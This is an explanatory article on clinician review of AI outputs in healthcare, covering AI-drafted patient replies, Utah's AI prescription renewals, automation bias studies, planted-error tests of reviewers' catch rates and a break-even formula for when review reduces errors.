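# Deferral to clinicians as a safeguard for AI in healthcare: what it protects, what it costs, and where it is needed

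## What deferral to a clinician is, and the dispute about it

Deferral to a clinician means that a doctor, nurse or other qualified professional reviews an AI system's output before it is used, or takes over the case altogether. It is the usual safety condition on AI in healthcare. The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them, according to *Clinician in the loop*, a critical article in *The BMJ* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026). The arrangement is commonly called a "clinician in the loop", meaning that a clinician must approve an AI output, or can change it, before it affects a patient. Supporters think this protects against the AI's mistakes. Critics doubt that clinicians catch enough of those mistakes, or think that the checking does patients more harm than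 good.

### From draft to signature

Suppose a woman who takes a blood thinner uses MyChart, the patient portal of the medical records company Epic, to ask her clinic whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. BJC HealthCare and the Washington University School of Medicine in St. Louis use an Epic tool called Augmented Response Technology (ART) to draft replies to such messages. According to WashU IT, the university's computing department, ART reads the message and relevant parts of her medical record and drafts a reply, which her physician or another member of the care team edits, discards or accepts. The tool cannot send anything itself, and once a physician has approved the reply, the advice is the physician's. *Should health systems disclose when they're using AI?*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that at UC San Diego Health the reply also carries a notice that software generated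 part of it, with the name of the physician who reviewed and edited it.

Now suppose the draft tells her that ibuprofen is fine. Ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in someone on a blood thinner, so her safety depends on whether the person reviewing the draft notices the error. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) cites evaluations in which 6% of AI-drafted replies contained invented content and 7.1% posed a risk of severe harm. Those evaluations predate the current models, which may do better.

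Health systems want the drafts because the number of patient messages is rising. Patients sent 153% more messages in 2025 than in 2020, according to Olsen (2026), in *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds*, and clinicians in the St. Louis system alone receive more than 5 million a year.

### Four arrangements

The reply to the woman with the sore knee is an example of review of every output, in which a clinician checks each AI output before anyone acts on it. Most tools that write text for clinicians work this way. With the patient's permission, AI scribes record a visit and draft a note for the doctor to correct and complete. Memorial Hermann (2026), a Houston health system, uses an Epic tool to draft plain-language comments on test results for a clinician to edit. Some imaging software also works this way. *PI-RADSAI*, a prostate MRI system described in *Human-in-the-Loop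 Artificial Intelligence*, offers an assessment that the radiologist can confirm, modify or reject. This arrangement doesn't guarantee careful checking. In a pilot of AI-drafted visit notes, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* found that physicians had left 143 of 960 notes unchanged. Some of those notes may have been right as drafted, so the figure doesn't establish how many of them a physician read carefully.

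Under selective deferral, the AI decides some cases alone and passes the rest to a clinician under a stated rule. The rule includes a deferral threshold, the score or condition at which the AI passes a case to the clinician. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, a case study of European rules for medical software, examines a prostate MRI system of this type. The software rules out disease on the clearer scans and sends uncertain ones to manual review. Staff can also send a scan to a radiologist, for example if the image quality is poor.

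In sampled review, clinicians check a fraction of AI decisions after those decisions have taken effect. This is too late to protect the patients whose cases are sampled, but it can alert the clinic that a tool has started to go wrong. It therefore makes most sense as a way to monitor high-volume tools that already run under one of the other arrangements.

In autonomous operation, the AI's decision takes effect without a clinician seeing that case. The example that has drawn most attention is in Utah, which lets an AI agent from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as hypertension, diabetes and depression. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains that physicians review the output for the first 250 patients. Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription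 pilot* reports that the system should then begin to make renewal decisions without direct human oversight. It still escalates some cases to doctors, so the programme as a whole is selective deferral, but it is autonomous operation for patients whose renewals are not escalated. The threshold for escalation has already caused argument. Zach Boyd, who heads Utah's AI office, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Doctronic had been overly cautious and often sent uncontroversial decisions to doctors.

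The arrangement can differ between two tools from the same company. TechTarget's *Epic's Ask Emmie offers EHR-backed AI chatbot option for patients* reports that Epic also has a chatbot, Ask Emmie, which the company says can answer patients' health questions inside the portal. The woman with the sore knee could ask the chatbot instead of her clinic.

### How to count an AI's errors

Toro-Tobon and colleagues begin with an endocrinologist who examines a lump in a patient's thyroid and judges it a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. A yes-or-no tool like this can give a false positive, flagging disease in a patient who does not have it, or a false negative, missing disease in a patient who does. The table uses invented figures for 1,000 thyroid lumps, 50 of them cancerous.

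| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags the lump | 45 | 95 (false positives) | 140 |
| AI clears the lump | 5 (false negatives) | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom the AI flags, here 45 of 50, or 90%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it clears, here 855 of 950, which is also 90%. Even so, about two thirds of the alarms are false, because healthy patients far outnumber sick ones. If the AI raised alarms at a lower score, it would find some of the 5 missed cancers but add to the 95 false alarms.

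The arrangement determines which of these errors a clinician could correct. A doctor who reviews only the flagged lumps looks at 140 cases and can dismiss the false alarms, but never sees the 5 missed cancers. To have a chance of catching those, the doctor must also review the 860 unflagged cases, or 172 for each missed cancer.

A clinician who reviews the AI's outputs may not correct its errors, so the review has to be measured separately. The catch rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that the reviewing clinician corrects. A wrongful override happens when the clinician replaces a correct output with a wrong decision. If the doctor reviews all 1,000 lumps and corrects 60 of the AI's 100 errors, the catch rate is 60%. If the same doctor also wrongly overrides 5% of the 900 correct outputs, that adds 45 errors, so the review removes only 15 on balance. Whether patients benefit from that reduction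 depends on which errors were removed and which were added, since a missed cancer usually does more harm than an unneeded biopsy.

### The argument for a clinician in every decision

The American Medical Association (AMA) and the American College of Physicians (ACP) are the most prominent defenders of the clinician's role. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, told Axios, "Physicians have to be in the loop" (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026), and the ACP (2026) urged Utah's medical licensing board to preserve physician oversight of renewals. They argue from four premises, which do not all support the same arrangement.

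The basic one is that a clinician's errors differ from the AI's. A checker who is wrong on exactly the same cases as the AI adds nothing. Suppose the AI and the clinician each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly 10% of the time, independently. Both are wrong in only 1% of cases, but they disagree in 18%, and in half of those the AI is right. A clinician who always sticks to her own answer will still be wrong 10% of the time. She gets near 1% only if she can tell which of them is wrong when they disagree, and that is the endocrinologist's difficulty.

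Clinicians can catch the mistakes some tools make. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people reviewed notes made by speech recognition. Speech software mishears words, and a doctor who was in the room can often recognise a misheard word. Review may not help as much when the reviewer has no memory of the visit to compare with the draft.

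Another argument for deferral is that clinicians know things about the patient that nobody gave the AI. Alan Smith, who chairs the Utah board, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that when he sees people after six months, he often finds that their medical history or situation has changed. He pointed out that Doctronic's list includes blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) concluded in its letter to the state that every refill requires reassessing the dose, side effects, possible drug interactions and whether the medicine still works. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* gives some support to the idea that clinicians know things the AI does not. It found that when they edited AI-drafted visit notes, they frequently fixed apparent factual discrepancies, added details particular to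 their specialty and toned down overly definite diagnostic wording.

What a review adds depends on the reviewer. A doctor who examined the patient last week brings new information, while one who approves a renewal from the same record the AI processed adds only her judgment unless she contacts the patient.

A third premise is that someone must be able to stop a harmful action. In MyChart, the clinician does this by discarding the draft. This ability matters most when harm is quick or irreversible. But someone can stop a tool without reading everything it produces. A rule that sends riskier cases to a doctor, along with a way to suspend the system, would provide some of the same protection.

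Finally, someone must answer for the decision. Whyte told Fortune (2026) that medicine is about "judgment, context, and accountability." A patient who comes to harm can demand an explanation from a named physician, and a professional board can discipline that physician, but neither can do much with a language model. This is the only one of the four premises that a signature alone satisfies, which is a weakness because a physician can sign for an error she had no realistic chance of finding. *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, a commentary on AI scribes, warns against confusing formal responsibility with effective oversight. Toro-Tobon and colleagues go further and argue that having a clinician in the loop moves responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. Legal liability is a separate and largely unsettled question.

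### Two arguments against

Critics make two arguments that are easy to run together, though either could be right without the other.

One objection is that review may not catch the errors. Clinicians are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. *For the record* observes that omissions are especially hard to spot because the reader has to recognise what is absent. In one simulation reported by Medical Economics, all but one physician sent at least one AI-drafted reply that contained an error. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* likewise suggests that physicians may struggle to notice when a diagnostic AI malfunctions. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports that W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of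 Michigan, thinks oversight of medical AI relies too much on individual clinicians. In *Who's really in the loop?*, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) describe the practice as closer to symbolic reassurance than to protection. They add that oversight built around one supposedly neutral reviewer will miss harms to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups.

People who accept this argument draw opposite conclusions from it. Robert Steinbrook of the advocacy group Public Citizen expects clinicians to approve whatever the AI recommends, and opposes letting AI refill prescriptions autonomously. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, a 2026 *JAMA* opinion piece co-written by former White House health adviser Zeke Emanuel, favours letting AI work alone on cognitive tasks such as diagnosis. It gives the further reason that doctors who correct a superior AI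 are likely to make its results worse. A low catch rate is compatible with both positions, so deciding between them requires evidence on how good the AI is without review.

The other argument is that doctors who spend time approving correct outputs have less time for other patients, which would be true even if clinicians caught every error. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that software in a large New York health system drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that received no response, and so added to the review burden. Heavy editing can also cancel out the time a draft saves. A researcher quoted in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) thinks that someone who has to change three quarters of a message may be better off writing it from scratch.

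Utah officials told Fortune that AI renewals would prevent lapses in medication and take some work off doctors, especially in rural areas, where staff have little time to spare. They are comparing an AI renewal with a patient running out of tablets, whereas the licensing board is comparing it with a proper reassessment by a doctor. Both comparisons are fair for some patients, and the dispute is partly about how many patients each one fits.

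The two arguments also call for different remedies. If clinicians miss errors, they need better conditions for review, or the AI needs to improve until review matters less. If review takes too much time, clinicians need to review fewer cases, and someone has to choose which ones. The people involved don't fall into clear camps either. The physician Robert Wachter has argued that AI-aided physicians will provide the highest tier of care and AI alone the "economy class," yet he joined Emanuel and Alon Bergman in proposing a licensing regime for autonomous clinical AI, as Axios' *Future of Health Care* reported.

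### What a reviewer needs

Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen argue in a 2026 commentary in *npj Digital Medicine*, summarised in Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, that a clinician's involvement protects patients only under four conditions. The clinician must know the system (epistemic capacity), have enough time to check its output (cognitive space), have the authority to dispute its recommendations (decisional authority), and be able in practice to step in (intervention effectiveness). Yu (2026) repeats these terms in *Preventive governance for patient-centred medical AI*. Van de Sande and colleagues make the organisation responsible for building in these conditions, from the purchase of a system to its retirement, instead of relying on individual vigilance.

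The physician with the ibuprofen draft clearly has two of the four, the authority to discard it and the ability to intervene, since nothing leaves the inbox without her. Her knowledge is less certain, because she would need to know which parts of the record ART accessed and whether they included the medication list. On a busy day, she is most likely to lack time. The endocrinologist may have plenty of time but still find it hard to use his authority. If he overrides the AI, he has to document and justify skipping the biopsy, and he could be blamed if the lump turns out to be cancer.

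Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues (2026), in *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, treat the conditions as dependent on one another, so a clear explanation of an AI output does not help a reviewer who lacks the time or authority to act on it. They would also apply the test to one named reviewer and one task. A doctor might be able to check a reply about ibuprofen well but struggle to check an AI-written discharge summary for a premature baby, where the relevant knowledge is spread across records, nurses' bedside observations and the family. They developed the idea from 64 public Reddit threads and did not observe any AI-assisted discharges, so it remains a proposal for hospitals to test.

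## Testing whether clinicians catch the AI's errors

Even if a hospital gives its reviewers time, authority and a clear account of how the AI works, it may not know how many errors they catch. Its ordinary records don't show this, because missed errors and correct outputs are both recorded as approvals when a reviewer accepts them. Edits are also a poor measure of how many errors reviewers catch. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine ophthalmologists answered 144 questions about cataract surgery, some from scratch and some by editing AI drafts. Much of the editing adapted generic answers to local practice and patients' expectations, which a doctor could do thoroughly while still overlooking a wrong dose.

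Counting the errors that clinicians report doesn't test whether they catch the AI's errors, because the count leaves out any they miss. In the scribe pilot behind *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used AI to draft 7,545 notes, and physicians evaluated 356 of them. Taylor (2026) reports that 337 of the 356 (94.7%) were free from significant errors, but an error that the evaluating physician missed would not have been counted. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that ran three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations and verified at least one failure in 31.3% of the resulting notes. The figures aren't directly comparable because the products and the definitions of failure differ, but some of the gap may come from differences in who checked the notes.

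### Planting known errors

A better method is to plant errors. Someone who knows the right answers takes a set of correct outputs, introduces an error into each, and mixes them with ordinary outputs. The reviewers can be told that a test is under way, but not which outputs contain the planted errors. The tester then counts how many of those errors the reviewers correct. An error does not count as caught if a reviewer notices it but replaces it with another error. If the test runs in a live clinic, someone also has to stop any planted error the reviewers fail to correct from reaching a patient.

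Suppose a clinic plants 40 errors and its doctors correct 26 of them, a catch rate of 65%. The standard error is √(0.65 × 0.35 / 40), or about 7.5 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 50% to 80%. If the clinic then trained its doctors and they caught 30 of another 40, it couldn't tell whether the training had helped. With 400 planted errors at the same catch rate, the interval would narrow to about 60% to 70%.

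Even these intervals assume that the results are independent. Ten doctors who each review the same four errors also produce 40 results, but the catch rate will depend heavily on how hard those four errors are to spot.

Large tests are slow if the clinic wants them to resemble normal work. Planting 40 errors at a rate of one per 100 outputs takes 4,000 outputs. The 31 physicians in the scribe pilot produced about that many notes in a month. Three physicians working at the same rate would need most of a year.

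Making a good test error is also difficult. Fox, who works at the company Composo, and colleagues built pairs of notes to test automated checkers, removing a known fact from one note in many of the pairs. Only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed verification. Most of the others failed because the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note or because the note no longer read naturally. The team also audited 98 notes that clinicians had written as reference answers, and found at least one material discrepancy with the transcript in every one. A hospital that used such notes as its answer key would score reviewers against a faulty standard. The hospital also needs a written rule for grading the severity of errors. Two AI models that graded the same missing details without such a rule agreed barely more often than chance would predict.

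The test has to include correct AI outputs and count how often clinicians wrongly override them, since a clinician who rejected everything would catch every error. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an experiment with dermatologists, shows the problem. When the dermatologists were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 487 of 569 cases (85.6%). They resisted this bad advice mainly because they resisted nearly all advice from the AI. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they took its advice in only 139 of 1,384 cases (about 10%).

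### Wrong drafts and wrong diagnoses

The simulation reported by Medical Economics is the experiment closest to the ibuprofen draft. Researchers from MedStar Health, Georgetown University and the Naval Research Laboratory asked 20 primary care physicians to review 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained significant errors. One draft had a typo in the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third did not flag urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when the child had diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

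At least 65% of the physicians missed each error, and between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. Twenty doctors and four errors are too few to give a precise catch rate, but the rate was low for all four errors, even though they were very different and two could have killed a patient.

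Wrong advice also harms diagnosis when doctors are free to ignore it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan, in which 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the suggestions for three cases contained deliberate errors. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those who got unaltered suggestions, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. They ranked the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, against 90.5% for the other group.

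*When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. The averages therefore include physicians who never saw the planted errors, and probably understate the effect on those who did. The trial used GPT-4o, which newer models have long since surpassed. The model's age matters less here than in a test of the AI itself, because the researchers wrote the errors and measured how physicians responded.

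Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found a larger effect in an earlier mammography experiment. They gave radiologists suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists rated 20% correctly, the moderately experienced 25% and the very experienced 46%, so even the most experienced group caught fewer than half of the errors. In *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) cautions that evidence of this kind comes from single studies or studies with limited designs and doesn't establish how large the effects are.

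The published measures can also make reviewers look better at catching errors than they are. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone and then again after seeing an AI's answer. The AI helped overall, raising their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician had started with the right answer and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 64.6% of cases. But that figure leaves out the cases in which the physician had also started wrong. The published counts imply that the AI was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. Physicians had started right in 48 of these and kept the right answer in 31. In the other 44, they had started wrong and never reached the right answer. They therefore caught the AI's error in 31 of 92 cases, or about 34%.

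*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes that health systems audit how often their clinicians and an AI make mistakes on the same cases, as happened in those 44. Before deploying a tool, a hospital can have its doctors answer a set of cases unaided and compare their mistakes with the AI's.

### An AI that gets worse

An AI may also get worse after performing well for months, for instance because of a technical fault or a change in its input data. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, by Nadine Schlicker and colleagues (2026), tested whether doctors would notice. Forty-eight participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then lowered its accuracy over four blocks of ten recordings, from 90% to 60%, 50% and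 finally 0%. In the last block, they also showed an image of the sound that didn't match the audio, as an extra sign of a malfunction.

The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. After the experiment, only 12.5% mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and 37.5% said so when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

Participants corrected some of the errors and were more accurate than the AI in each of the three blocks with reduced reliability. In the last block every AI answer was wrong, so their 58% accuracy means they caught 58% of its errors. That is a higher rate than the physicians achieved with the drafted messages, but the heart-sound task had only two possible answers, so someone who ignored the AI and guessed at random would have caught about half of its errors. In all three blocks, participants using the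 AI were also less accurate than those working unaided, so they prevented only part of the harm.

Half of the participants had to classify each sound before seeing the AI's answer, and could then revise. This is a form of "cognitive forcing", which is meant to make people think a case through before a suggestion can sway them. It did not improve performance overall. In the last block, participants who classified first did worse (52%) than those who saw the AI's answer first (65%).

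A possible reason is that the group that judged first lost confidence in their unaided answers, even though the accuracy of those answers stayed about the same throughout. Their confidence fell sooner than their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the AI's advertised 96% accuracy led participants to doubt themselves when they disagreed with it. If so, forming an independent opinion was not enough, because they gave it up too easily.

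The sample was mostly junior, with 18 final-year medical students, 19 residents and only 11 experienced physicians. The study found no effect of experience, but with so few experienced physicians it could easily have missed one. Participants worked on a laptop, with no patient to examine and almost no clinical history. Few doctors will meet an AI that is wrong ten times in a row. Everyone also completed the blocks in the same order, so tiredness could have affected the results, although their accuracy without the AI stayed steady, which counts against that.

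Doctors might catch more of an AI's errors if they could see what happened to their patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave physicians that information in two experiments. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of them highly sensitive to a new drug and half less sensitive, but the labels had no bearing on whether the drug worked. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100.

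| Experiment | AI's label | Patients treated | Average rating of the drug | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works | Highly sensitive | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Drug works | Less sensitive | 56% | 51 | 50 |
| Drug does nothing | Highly sensitive | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Drug does nothing | Less sensitive | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

In both experiments the physicians believed the label over the recoveries they had watched, and in the second they also came to believe that a useless drug worked. Following the AI may have left them with too little evidence, because on average they left only six or seven of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated and so had very few untreated recoveries to compare with the treated ones.

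Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that it may be sensible for a doctor who knows nothing about the disease to follow an AI, and that real clinicians have much more information. The study also relied on participants to report their own profession on a survey platform. Deference to the AI can excuse the physicians' treatment decisions more easily than their ratings of the drug, since they had all the evidence they needed to rate it. A hospital would be unwise to rely on individual doctors to notice from outcomes that a tool has started to misclassify patients.

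### Why clinicians miss errors

Automation bias explains part of this. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7% of assessments an expert abandoned a correct estimate because of a wrong one from the AI. Earlier research in other specialties found rates of 6% to 11%. These rates are lower than the miss rates in the message simulation, but they include only cases in which the doctor was right to begin with.

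The bias is older than current AI. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of computer-read electrocardiograms in which clinicians accepted a wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, this led to unnecessary drugs to control heart rhythm or prevent clots.

Experience gives some protection against the AI's errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms on 20 brain scans with and without AI. Where the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 with or without it. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review,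 also found studies in which experts were less likely to follow incorrect advice. But more than half of the wrong suggestions still misled the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment, so assigning a senior reviewer doesn't ensure that errors are caught.

Clinicians also miss errors because they check a tool less carefully when it is almost always right, which AHRQ calls "vigilance decrement." The researchers who ran the message simulation suspected that this had affected their physicians, even though 4 of the 18 drafts were wrong. In the Pakistani trial, half of the cases in the group with altered advice contained planted errors. Errors in real use may be much rarer. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation of AI-written notes that found invented content at a rate of 1.47% and omissions at 3.45%. Experiments may therefore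 overstate how often doctors catch errors in ordinary work, though doctors may also take more care when a real patient is involved.

Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) conclude in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* that health systems shouldn't rely on clinicians' vigilance alone to make AI safe, and they propose ways to design clinical work to support it. Their point becomes more important as AI improves. Suppose an AI is wrong in 10% of cases and doctors catch 60% of its errors. Errors then reach 4% of patients. If a better AI is wrong in 1% of cases, and doctors who have learned to trust it catch only 20% of its errors, errors reach 0.8% of patients. Patients are safer despite the lower catch rate, but doctors correct only one in every 500 outputs they review.

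Time pressure is another cause, although the evidence on it is less clear. Rosbach and colleagues had their experts assess half of the images under a time limit. The limit made the experts rely more on the AI and, when they went wrong, end up further from the truth, but it did not make them abandon correct estimates more often. Time pressure may therefore make reviewers' errors worse rather than more frequent, at least when the task is to estimate a number. Other research on people working with automation has found that time pressure sometimes increases and sometimes reduces their reliance on it.

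Some errors can't be detected from the output alone. According to Fox and colleagues, two of the three scribes in the audit described physical examinations in their notes of telephone consultations. The doctor who made the call could spot the error, but a colleague who read the note a month later might see only a normal examination. Likewise, a draft that tells a patient she can take ibuprofen doesn't show that the AI overlooked her blood thinner. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify.

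Fox and colleagues cite a planted-error study in which physicians caught omissions at roughly the same rate as objective errors, so it is unclear whether omissions are the hardest errors for physicians to catch.

### What happened when researchers tested remedies

A tool could warn the reviewer when its output is uncertain. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* gives some reason to expect this to help. When wrong AI advice led examiners to change to a wrong decision, they tended to be less confident, and the AI's own assessment was often unstable. A flag might therefore have marked the right cases, but the researchers did not test one. A flag also would not help when the AI was wrong but confident. Explanations of the AI's reasoning have been studied for longer. They do not consistently reduce automation bias and can occasionally increase trust in wrong recommendations,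 according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

The AI in the dermatology experiment cited medical literature for its answers, and Chanda and colleagues asked the physicians whether the citations supported each answer. When the AI was right and the physician had been wrong, physicians adopted its answer in 76.9% of cases if they thought a citation supported it, and in 34% if they didn't. When the AI was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support for the AI's, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought a citation supported it. A citation that appears to support a wrong answer is clearly a hazard, but the numbers are small and the researchers did not randomise whether an answer seemed well supported, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference.

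A link to the patient's own record, by contrast, lets the reviewer check a fact about that patient. A link to the medication list would help the physician with the ibuprofen draft if she opened it. But having the source available doesn't ensure that a reviewer compares it carefully with the draft. The physicians in the dermatology experiment had the cited sources in front of them, yet they gave up a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases in which they had been right and the AI was wrong.

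Software could check the note against the transcript instead. Fox and colleagues tested AI models that read a consultation transcript and a draft note and looked for problems. Given a clean note and a flawed copy, these checkers scored the flawed copy lower 79% to 94% of the time when it contained added or altered content. For omissions the range was 50% to 63%, where 50% is chance. Rewording the instructions didn't help much. Having the model list the facts in the transcript first and then look for each one in the note helped more. The more sensitive of two versions flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 6.2% of clean ones. That is useful as an extra check, but it still misses most omissions.

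**Training.** All the physicians in the Pakistani trial had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, and the planted errors still misled them. Because both groups had the training, the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it. It does show that a course of this length doesn't make doctors safe reviewers. A hospital that relies on such a course should measure the share of errors its doctors catch before and after taking it.

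Schlicker and colleagues tested the remedy of judging first most directly, by randomising participants to judge before or after they saw the AI's answer. The remedy failed in their study. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* cites a 2014 trial, without AI, in which cognitive forcing failed to reduce diagnostic errors among medical students. Outside medicine, judging first looks more promising as a protection against wrong advice. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* found that people who had already judged whether two faces matched were sceptical when the AI disagreed. They felt more confident when they rejected wrong advice than when they made a mistake. But they felt no more confident when they rightly accepted correct advice than when they were wrong, so the same scepticism could also lead people to reject good advice.

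Participants in the heart-sound study had been told that their AI was 96% accurate, and judging first might work better with a tool that doctors regard as fallible. Judging first takes more of a doctor's time with any tool, but Schlicker and colleagues think it may help doctors keep their diagnostic skills. That would be a reason to use it even where it catches no additional errors.

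## Checking whether a clinician improves on the AI alone

A clinician who catches many of an AI's errors can still leave patients worse off than the AI alone would, because the clinician will sometimes replace a correct output with a wrong decision. Whether review reduces errors overall depends on how often the AI is wrong, how often the clinician corrects its errors, and how often the clinician overrides it when it is right.

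### The break-even error rate

Let e be the AI's error rate, c the catch rate and w the wrongful override rate, as a share of the AI's correct outputs. The AI is wrong in a share e of cases, and the clinician leaves 1 − c of those uncorrected. It is right in the other 1 − e, and the clinician spoils a share w of those. The error rate after review is therefore:

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

Without review it is simply e. Review helps when the errors it removes, ec, outnumber the errors it adds, (1 − e)w, which is the same as saying:

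e > w / (c + w)

Suppose a doctor catches 40% of the AI's errors and wrongly overrides 1% of its correct outputs. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, the doctor leaves 3% uncorrected and adds 0.95%, so review cuts the error rate to 3.95%. If the AI is wrong in only 1% of cases, the doctor leaves 0.6% and adds 0.99%, so review raises the error rate to 1.59%. With these rates, review reduces errors only when the AI is wrong in more than about 2.4% of cases (0.01/0.41).

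A 1% override rate does this much damage because correct outputs are so common. When the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, there are 99 correct outputs for each wrong one. A doctor who catches 40% of the errors therefore reduces the total number of errors only if they wrongly override fewer than about one in 250 correct outputs.

The formula does not include the doctor's accuracy when working alone. A doctor who is less accurate than the AI can still improve on it if she changes its answers mainly when they are wrong.

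In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians were more accurate with the AI than without it, but less accurate than the AI alone. The AI was wrong in 12.5% of decisions, and the physicians caught 34% of its errors. Their final accuracy of 82.6% implies that they also ended with a wrong answer in about 67 of the 644 decisions in which the AI was right, a wrongful override rate of about 10%. At these rates, the break-even point is an AI error rate of about 24%, well above the actual 12.5%.

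A planted-error test needs many correct outputs to measure wrongful overrides precisely. If doctors wrongly override 4 of 400 correct outputs, the estimated rate is 1%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.3% to 2.5%. If they also catch 40% of the errors, the break-even AI error rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 6%. The test would therefore not show whether review helps with a tool that is wrong in 2% of cases.

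The hospital also needs to know the AI's error rate. According to a rule of thumb in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which deals with work outside medicine, finding no errors in about 3/q outputs is enough to show that a tool's error rate is below a chosen limit q. A tool with an error rate of q would have a 5% chance of passing this check. For a limit of 2.4%, the hospital would need about 125 outputs with no errors. The rule assumes that the outputs are independent and that the checker would find every error, but the experiments on catch rates give little support for the second assumption.

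### Weighting errors by harm

The calculation so far counts every error equally, but medical errors are rarely equally harmful. If the errors a doctor catches are on average k times as harmful as the ones she adds, the break-even point becomes w/(kc + w). Suppose a doctor reviewing replies to patients catches dangerous advice about medicines, and her wrongful overrides mostly lead to unnecessary appointments. If k is 10, the break-even point falls from 2.4% to about 0.25%. Reviewing the tool with a 1% error rate would then reduce total harm, even though it increases the number of errors.

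Weighting errors by harm can also make review look worse than the AI alone. In the thyroid example, the AI missed 5 cancers and raised 95 false alarms, and a doctor who corrected 60 errors and added 45 reduced the total from 100 to 85. Suppose the doctor dismissed 59 false alarms and caught one missed cancer, but also cleared two cancers that the AI had flagged and added 43 false alarms. False alarms would fall from 95 to 79, but missed cancers would rise from 5 to 6. Review would then reduce harm only if a missed cancer counted for less than 16 unneeded biopsies, and most patients would probably count it for more.

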